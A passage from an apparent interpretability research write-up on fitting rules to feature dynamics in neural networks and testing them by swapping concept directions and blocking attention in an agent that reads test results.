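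The diagonal rule also prevents one feature from affecting another. In the Sokoban network, such a rule could capture how long a channel stays active, but not how one path suppresses another. Allowing every pair among 16,384 features to interact would require 268 million coefficients, so a researcher would need to choose a small set of pairs first. Attribution graphs could suggest which ones.

### Patching as a test of a fitted rule

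Researchers still rarely test fitted rules by intervening on language models. Harrasse and colleagues changed a model's activations by transplanting reasoning dynamics, but their experiment lacked the necessary controls. The clearest successes come from perturbing brains. The Jacobian lens offers a more interpretable perturbation. It can swap two concepts by exchanging an activation's coordinates along their two directions, leaving the component orthogonal to both unchanged.

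In the checkout example, a researcher could fit a rule to the lens readings for "passed" and "failed" across many episodes, then swap the two concepts in one of two copies of an agent that has just read a test result. If both copies receive the same tool outputs, the rule predicts how quickly the difference between the copies should fade. Swapping two unrelated concepts by the same amount would show whether any disturbance of that size has a similar effect.

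If the difference lasts for several turns, the researcher can stop later tokens from attending to the changed token. If the difference then disappears, it came from repeated lookups in the cache. If it remains, the model has probably copied the information to later tokens, and the researcher can block attention to those tokens one group at a time to trace the information's path.
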